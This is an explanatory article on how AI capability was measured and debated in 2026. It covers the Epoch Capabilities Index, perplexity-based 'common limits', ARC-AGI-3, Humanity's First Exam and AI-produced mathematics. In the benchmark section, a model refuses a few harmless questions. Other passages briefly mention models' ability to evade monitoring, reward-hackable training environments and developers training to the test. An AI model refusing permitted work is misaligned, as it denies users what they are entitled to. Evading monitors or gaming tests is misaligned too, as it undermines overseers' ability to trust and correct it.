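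An invented example has three models, Old, Middle and New, and two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both with a slope of 0.1. Old took only Easy, New took only Hard, and Middle took both. Rearranging the formula gives C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) ÷ α, where p is the score. Middle scored 88% on Easy and 27% on Hard, so its capability is 20 points above Easy's difficulty and 10 points below Hard's. Hard is therefore 30 points harder than Easy. Old scored 50% on Easy, which puts it level with Easy, and New scored 73% on Hard, which puts it 10 points above Hard. New is therefore 40 points more capable than Old, though they never took the same test. Setting Middle at 130 puts Old and Easy at 110, Hard at 140 and New at 150.

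| Model | Score on Easy | Score on Hard | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 5% (predicted) | 110 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 130 |
| New | 98% (predicted) | 73% | 150 |

In this example, New's estimated capability depends heavily on Middle's scores. If Middle had scored 20% on Hard instead of 27%, New's capability would come out almost four points higher, even with the same answers from New. Epoch AI also has to estimate the slopes, and four scores are too few for that. The real index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, so no single result has that much influence.

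Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once with Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each. For each model, it publishes the average capability estimate and a 90% interval. The calculation uses no release dates, company names or amounts of compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. This rule excludes models for which every benchmark was too hard or too easy, so Epoch AI needs a steady supply of difficult benchmarks to rate the strongest models.

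Epoch AI anchors the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Neither score has an uncertainty interval, because the uncertainty in every other score is relative to these two. These two values are arbitrary, and the scale has no maximum. If Epoch AI had put the anchors 100 points apart instead of 20, every gap would be five times larger with no change in the models.

Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper, and members of its safety team helped write it. Epoch AI has full rights over the index and publishes the code, so a skeptic can rerun the calculation.

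### What ten points mean

The effect of ten points depends on the test. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

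If one model scores ten points higher than another on the index, its odds of success on a test are e^(10α) times as high, which is about 2.2 times on WeirdML and 8 times on ARC-AGI. On a test that is very easy or very hard for both models, their scores will barely differ.

A ten-point gap is also well outside the usual margin of error. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in Epoch AI's trend data, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so it is clearly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 152.2. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, so it might be as good as Fable 5 or better.

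Equal steps on the scale are not equally useful. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model's expected score on it rises from 27% to 50% when the model goes from 130 to 140 on the index, and from 88% to 95% when it goes from 160 to 170. Both are 10-point gains on the index, but someone who can check the answers may value the first more, while someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised may value the second more.

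The order of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the distances between them, because using a different curve could change the distances without changing the order. Any claim that progress has doubled in speed compares these distances, so it may depend on which curve is used.

### Whether progress is accelerating

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate found a 90% acceleration starting in April 2024. The evidence for a speed-up in 2024 is fairly strong, since three of the four capability measures Epoch AI tested, including the ECI, fit an accelerating curve better than a straight line. The exact date is uncertain, partly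 because the early scores are imprecise. GPT-4's interval, for example, is more than nine points wide.

It is harder to tell whether there was another in 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 169 in the autumn, and Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in the November 11 issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. On November 17, Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2. If the best score had risen by 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5's score in June, it would have been about 168 by mid-November.

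The choice of starting date makes a large difference. The table gives the average rate from several record-setting models to Claude Fable 5.2.

| Starting model | Release | ECI | Points per year since |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 17 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 27 |

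Rates that rise toward the present could reflect acceleration or one unusually good release at the end, because a jump raises the rate more when it is spread over fewer months. If Fable 5.2's score is as uncertain as Fable 5's and the two errors are independent, the last rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 38 points a year. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov's LessWrong post of November 30, gives Epoch AI's fitted trend as 16.6 points a year, up from 14. That trend is a better summary than any row of the table because it uses all the record-setting models.

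The leading score also mixes companies that sped up at different times. A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread, splits the record by laboratory and finds that the pace of improvement doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores fit that account for Anthropic, whose best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 24 points a year from then to Fable 5.2. Many people attribute Anthropic's doubling to AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist suspects that it came from the same reinforcement learning boost that OpenAI had got a year earlier. If so, Anthropic's faster pace is little evidence of whether AI is speeding up its own development.

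This can't be the full explanation for 2026, because OpenAI sped up too. Its best score rose from 161.7 in April to roughly 174 in November, a rate of about 22 points a year. OpenAI had been training reasoning models for two years by then. A second acceleration is plausible, but the index's evidence for it comes from a few autumn releases.

### What one number hides

Suppose a mathematics test and an office-work test each have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. One model scores 80% in mathematics and 20% in office work, another has those scores reversed, and a third gets 50% on both. All three have an ECI of 150, because the formula assumes a single kind of ability and treats the differences between their scores as noise. But someone who wants help with a proof should prefer the first model.

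Epoch AI warns that a specialized model may score low on the index even if it is very capable in its own field. It publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics, which are a better guide for anyone with a specific use in mind. A single scale also works poorly for tests that are trivial for people but hard for models, because such a test has no single difficulty that applies to both.

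Scores also depend on which benchmarks the index includes. If Epoch AI added ten more programming tests, models that are good at programming would rise. Epoch AI aims for a diverse collection, but like most benchmark records, the index leans toward tasks with checkable answers, so a company's models could gain many points while remaining poor at tasks that require judgment. Both models at the top of the index fell short in Hong's office trial.

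Scores near the top of the scale are also less certain. The 90% interval is 3.4 points wide for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. The best models score close to the maximum on many of the older tests, so their position depends on the few that remain difficult.

### Perplexity, a measure that needs no test questions

Both the ECI and METR's chart depend on someone continually writing harder tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict unseen text, a measure that doesn't require harder tasks.

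A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Suppose it gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 to the correct tokens at four points in a text. The negative natural logarithms of these are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30. Their average, 1.15, is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. Perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, so the model was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens. Lower values of both measures mean better predictions.

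*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the better a model predicts a text, the more it can compress it, because a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. Pachocki thinks that most of AI's abilities come from learning to predict well and that other techniques mainly draw them out.

OpenAI tested 13 models on its own code, which it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, which are standard, the typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

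The idea has some experimental support. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes performed alike on other tasks when their pretraining loss was the same. But those models all used the same training text, tokenizer and type of network, none of which competing laboratories share.

### The steep fall of 2026

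*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 takes a little over five months at the newer rate, compared with more than three years at the older one.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the figures as evidence against the view that pretraining has stopped improving models. They support this for 2026, but they also show that pretraining added little at OpenAI for a long time before that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, are close together on the chart. Yet the two models' ECI scores are 27 points apart, so nearly all of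 that gain must have come from training after pretraining and from longer reasoning.

The long flat stretch may explain the steep one. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute within a few months. If so, OpenAI spent 2026 catching up, and the new rate should not last. This would also help explain OpenAI's fast rise on the ECI over the same period. The philosopher Toby Ord raised another possibility, that the test favors recent models because OpenAI trains them on more code.

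The ECI shows no speed-up close to sevenfold. In a METR research note of December 5, Kinniment, Shetty and a colleague suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, and that this might account for the mismatch. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports. The mismatch may also need less explanation than it seems to, because both scales have arbitrary units and nobody has shown that a fall of 0.01 in log-perplexity should correspond to the same number of ECI points at every level.

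### OpenAI's case for common limits

Pachocki wants developers to set limits on AI progress as well as track it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers agree on a level of perplexity and other measurements that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone for meeting that condition is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Once developers met the condition, they would set another limit, and so on.

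Perplexity has several advantages for this purpose. It changes smoothly, so a company can see when it is approaching a limit. It also doesn't saturate the way a benchmark does. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) grants that it has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks became obsolete. Finally, it works whether people or AI systems did the research, which matters if AI begins to improve itself faster than evaluators can write tests.

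OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Pachocki's post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile" and said that shared limits would be wise. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human ability and requiring safeguards before each step up. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had weakened its competitive position.

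### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using loss as the basis for a limit.

The most important one is that loss misses reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates the results for OpenAI's models:

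| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

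Ivanov's post estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Ivanov predicted the ECI of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released from January 2025 to July 2026, from their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year of the open-weight frontier. The interval for that share runs from 35% to 75%. The results were similar whether perplexity was measured on web text or on code, which weakens Ord's objection a little. If the estimate carries over to the leading laboratories, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move their researchers and compute to other methods.

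That shift also worries Kaplan, because reinforcement learning can reward behavior its designers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report. A rule that encouraged more of this training might make models less safe at a given level of ability, which is a serious objection to a limit on perplexity alone. Pachocki's proposal mentions "other measurements" but doesn't specify which ones or how much weight they would have.

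Kaplan also argues that the number is easy to manipulate. A company could change its training or the format of the evaluation so that loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be brilliant.

Even honestly reported figures are hard to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word. If two models assign a word the same probability, for a total loss of 2.0, the one that reads it as a single token has a log-perplexity of 2.0 and the one that reads it as two tokens averages 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for the difference in tokens. An outside body could hold a shared set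 of unseen text so that both companies are measured on the same data, but someone would have to replace the text regularly, as with any private benchmark.

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss, namely the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring overall capability runs into the same problem with saturated tests as the ECI, and the other two are harder to measure than loss or capability. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that Kaplan suggests evaluators might work inside the laboratories, while OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier. Such access would help with tracking progress as well as limiting it. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the one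 from November is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's index.

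## ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's First Exam, two tests that people find easy

Many of the tests behind the Epoch Capabilities Index are hard because they demand expertise, so a model can do well on them partly by recalling what it has read. Some researchers instead look for tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for leading models. These tasks require little knowledge, so a model that fails them must lack something other than knowledge.

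The AI researcher François Chollet started the best-known series of such tests, ARC-AGI, in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2*, the May 2025 paper on the second version, reports a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3. By December Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

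### Games with no instructions

The third version, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the puzzles with small video games. In one of them, labeled tu93, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. New players aren't told this. They see only a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and have to press keys to discover which cells move, what blocks them, what the guards do and what counts as winning. The game is turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

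The score depends on how many actions the agent needs:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the human figure for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. If an agent matches the human figure on the first three levels of a five-level game, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × ¼ + 0) ÷ 15, or 47%, despite completing four levels.

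ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten testers finished every level of each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. A score of 100% is therefore well above what a typical person achieves.

### The standard and adapted setups

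When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. An agent that finished only the first level of every five-level game, at human pace, would have scored 6.7%.

On ARC Prize's standard setup, the model gets a short prompt telling it to win the game, and the scaffold carries its written notes from one move to the next. In July, OpenAI found that the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

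ARC Prize replied that a setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September it began publishing a second score alongside the standard one, using an adapter that applies each company's own way of preserving reasoning and shortening long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for GPT-6 Astra. The standard scores for November's models come from Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

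| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list doesn't label the setup for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it almost certainly used the adapter, given the model's standard score.

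The standard column is better for comparing models with one another, though its scores partly depend on how well a model chooses what to write down. The adapter column is the fairer comparison with people, because human testers could remember their plans between key presses. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapter at every reasoning level, while its standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Most of the points it lost on the standard setup therefore seem to be due to lost memory.

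Any claim about progress should compare scores within one column. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized using 99.9% as GPT-6 Astra's headline score when the same model got 62.7% on the standard setup. Even on the standard setup, the best score rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months.

ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But running it at its highest reasoning setting cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, compared with roughly $13 per attempt for a human tester.

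### How Humanity's First Exam chose its questions

ARC-AGI-3 measures whether an agent can learn something new. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do simple things every time. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

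The researchers, who work at Google, wrote new questions based on the kinds of simple mistakes that people share on social media. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if reviewers found it simple, relatable and surprising for a model to fail. They then wrote variants, for example with different names or a different layout, and kept only those that at least one model got wrong at least once. Four people answered each original question, and the researchers dropped any question that fewer than three of them got right. After an audit for ambiguity, 136 families of four questions remained, for a total of 544.

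Building a test from questions that older models failed makes models look less reliable than they are on everyday questions. Suppose models fail 100 of 10,000 easy questions and a test consists of just those 100. A new model that fails three of them scores 97% on the test, but if it fails nothing else, it answers 99.97% of the 10,000 correctly. Such a test can also make newer models look more reliable than they are, because it can miss weaknesses that older models didn't have.

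The filter was also fairly weak. Five models made four attempts each at a question. If each of those 20 attempts independently had a 97% chance of success, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one error. Some questions probably got in because a single attempt failed, which helps explain how models can score high on a test whose questions were selected for model failures.

### A model's best and its consistent performance

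The five leading models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency by running every question six times. If a model gets a question right on five of its six tries, its single-try score for that question is 83%. Its best-of-four score is 100%, because any four of the six tries include at least one success. Its score for getting all four right is 33%, because only five of the 15 possible sets of four tries leave out the error.

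The strictest measure requires a model to answer each of the four questions in a family correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in a row. The five leading models averaged 86%, and GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%. Small differences between models grow under this rule. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure, partly because it refused to answer a few harmless questions.

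Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability, since they solve nearly every family at least once in 16 tries. But those tries cover four different questions, so a model can solve a family and still fail some of its questions every time. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.8% on a single try and 97.9% when any of four tries may succeed, so it nearly always fails the same few questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall on the strict measure comes from questions that a model missed all six times. Users can catch an occasional slip by asking again, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

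Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, mostly through misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. This is partly because 58% of the questions include an image. But longer reasoning also helps much less with images, since a model that has misread one can't easily fix the error by thinking longer. On the strict measure, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

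The weakness may not last. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% on the vision families, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about ten weeks later, scored 90.2%.

People do best on vision and worst on mathematics and language, the reverse of the models. They correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set. That is below the leading models' single-try scores, even though the researchers had removed questions that people found hard. No one measured how consistent people are over 16 attempts, so the models' 86% does not show that models are less reliable than people.

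### How errors add up over many steps

Consistency matters most when an agent has to take many steps and one mistake ruins the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 97% per step, the chance of completing twenty steps is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
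| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A two-point gain on a benchmark, from 97% to 99%, removes two-thirds of the errors. Because errors compound across steps, that can turn a long process that succeeds about half the time into a fairly dependable one. Similar compounding may help explain why METR's 80% time horizons are so much shorter than its 50% ones.

A model's errors often cluster. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on Humanity's First Exam were independent, a 97.8% success rate would mean getting all 16 answers right in 70% of runs, but it did so in 92.4%. Its errors are concentrated in a few questions, so most question families contain none of them. An agent whose weaknesses are similarly concentrated will complete most jobs and fail repeatedly on those that contain a step it cannot do.

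The formula also fails when an agent can notice and correct its errors. If it catches two-thirds of its mistakes before they do harm, a 97% success rate per step becomes 99%, and success over twenty steps rises from 54% to 82%. ARC-AGI-3 makes errors easier to catch because the game responds to every move. In tu93, GPT-6 Astra ran on a scaffold that let it write code, and it built a program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. A wrong guess about a patrol uses up a few actions and provides information. A model that miscounts coffee mugs gets no such feedback, and neither does an agent that copies the wrong figure from a scanned invoice, unless something later in the job is inconsistent with it.

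### General ability or training for the test

The scores could have risen this quickly because models have become better at reasoning in general, or because developers train on whatever a prominent test measures. ARC Prize believes developers did this with the first two versions, intentionally or not. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC's data uses the same numbering, but the prompt had not explained it. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful attempts, potentially millions of them.

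ARC Prize published only 25 ARC-AGI-3 games and deliberately made the private ones different. This makes it harder to prepare, but a developer could still train on large numbers of invented games. Specialized systems have also done well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in this year's competition scored above 85% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner, and that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. These systems run offline, so they cannot query a leading company's model. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 are evidently possible without that model's broad abilities.

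Skill at the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 carries over less well to the games in ARC-AGI-3 than it would if it were purely general. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, although its setup may explain some of the gap.

Humanity's First Exam provides better evidence of general improvement. The researchers finished writing the questions in July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models came out after that. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 both came out before the test was published, and in the ten weeks between them the single-try score rose from 85.7% to 93.4%. Anthropic may well have trained the newer model on counting and reading images, but if the model can now count objects in pictures it has never seen, it has still learned the general skill.

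Both explanations are probably partly right, with training for the test playing a larger part in ARC-AGI-2 than in the other two. The ARC-AGI-3 results most directly support the claim that leading models can now learn an unfamiliar game with fixed rules. ARC Prize says that this is not proof of artificial general intelligence, since the real world is much more open-ended. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of claims about AI, called the result impressive but expected many problems on open-ended work. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. Players of the games must also work out an unstated goal, but each game has one correct goal and shows when the player has reached it.

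## Open problems in mathematics solved with AI

No one knows the answer to an open problem, so a model that solves one can't be repeating a solution it has read, though it will usually build on published ideas. With a benchmark question, the answer may have leaked into the model's training data. The hard part with an open problem is knowing whether a proposed solution is right, but in mathematics a computer can now settle that.

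### How a computer checks a proof

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a program can check each one. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and Mathlib is its shared library of definitions and theorems. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

A reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a file defined a prime as any odd number, the proof would take one line, since every even number n is the sum of the odd numbers 1 and n − 1. Lean's kernel would accept it, because the theorem is true under that definition. On November 12 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask of any AI-written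 Lean proof. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) summarizes them: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof is valid.

Writing formal proofs used to be slow work for experts, and AI was bad at it until this summer. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a May paper from Meta that claimed to formalize 26 textbooks was full of errors. In early September, Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of code, and experts found that it worked. By November 9, the same job took 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math then formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no person had fully understood. Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

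### From the Olympiad to research problems

In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Laboratories were still testing models on grade-school mathematics in 2024, according to an OpenAI post quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Two of the model's developers told Scientific American that they had used reinforcement learning and let the model think for hours instead of minutes. Olympiad problems are new each year, but their setters know the solutions, and a strong student can solve them in an afternoon.

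The First Proof challenge of February 2026 was closer to research, with ten questions from specialists who had found proofs but not published them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives an internal model's attempts at all ten. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts judged at least five likely to be correct, but one that OpenAI had been confident about was wrong. OpenAI's researchers sometimes asked the model to refine or clarify an argument, and they used ChatGPT to help check the proofs.

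In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came out around the start of August and presented results by an early version of GPT-6 Astra on problems in areas from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography. In September OpenAI announced that a model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

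These results also started arguments about how much of the work was new. In *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Howlett reports mathematicians' objections to how OpenAI produced the August results, and the Navier–Stokes announcement led to a dispute over credit. A proof can be correct and new as a whole even if its main idea came from someone else. Solving an open problem therefore shows that the model didn't memorize the answer, but not how far it had to go beyond the literature.

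### The October release and its corrections

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science alone. The combinatorics list includes a result that five colors are not enough to color the plane so that any two points one unit apart have different colors. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

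One day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, while others only clarified assumptions or updated a citation.

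Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge, says OpenAI counted 300 main results with Lean proofs among the 719 remaining manuscripts. Quanta Magazine puts the share with Lean proofs at about a third. If some 420 manuscripts had no formal proof, the three withdrawals equal 0.7% of that group. The true error rate is probably higher, because no one can read 420 research papers in a day, but it would have to be many times higher than 0.7% for most of the unformalized results to be wrong.

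Human mathematicians make mistakes too. Axiom Math found 96 errors, all repairable, that had built up over decades in work specialists had read. The October manuscripts appeared all at once, and some depend on others, so a single mistake can invalidate several papers. A result from this collection without a formal proof deserves about as much trust as an unread preprint from a capable stranger.

The release also left the checking to people who had not asked for it. An association of professional mathematicians called the release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, shared the association's statement. OpenAI replied that it welcomes review and withdraws papers it cannot repair.

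### How fast computers can multiply matrices

One of the October manuscripts gave a faster way to multiply matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. The usual way to do better is to find a method for small matrices that saves some multiplications, then cut large matrices into small blocks and apply it repeatedly (Quanta Magazine, 2024). The exponent can't go below 2, because the computer has to write down all n² entries of the answer. Decades of work had reduced it to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually.

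OpenAI's method reduced the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25. The table leaves out constant factors and counts only the power of n.

| Matrix size n | n³ | n^2.37 | n^2.25 | Saving from 2.37 to 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 13 million | 5.6 million | 2.3 times |
| 10,000 | 1 trillion | 3 billion | 1 billion | 3 times |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹⁸ | 166 trillion | 32 trillion | 5.2 times |

The saving is n^0.12, which grows slowly. Methods with very low exponents also tend to have very large constant factors, so the result matters much more for theory than for practical computing.

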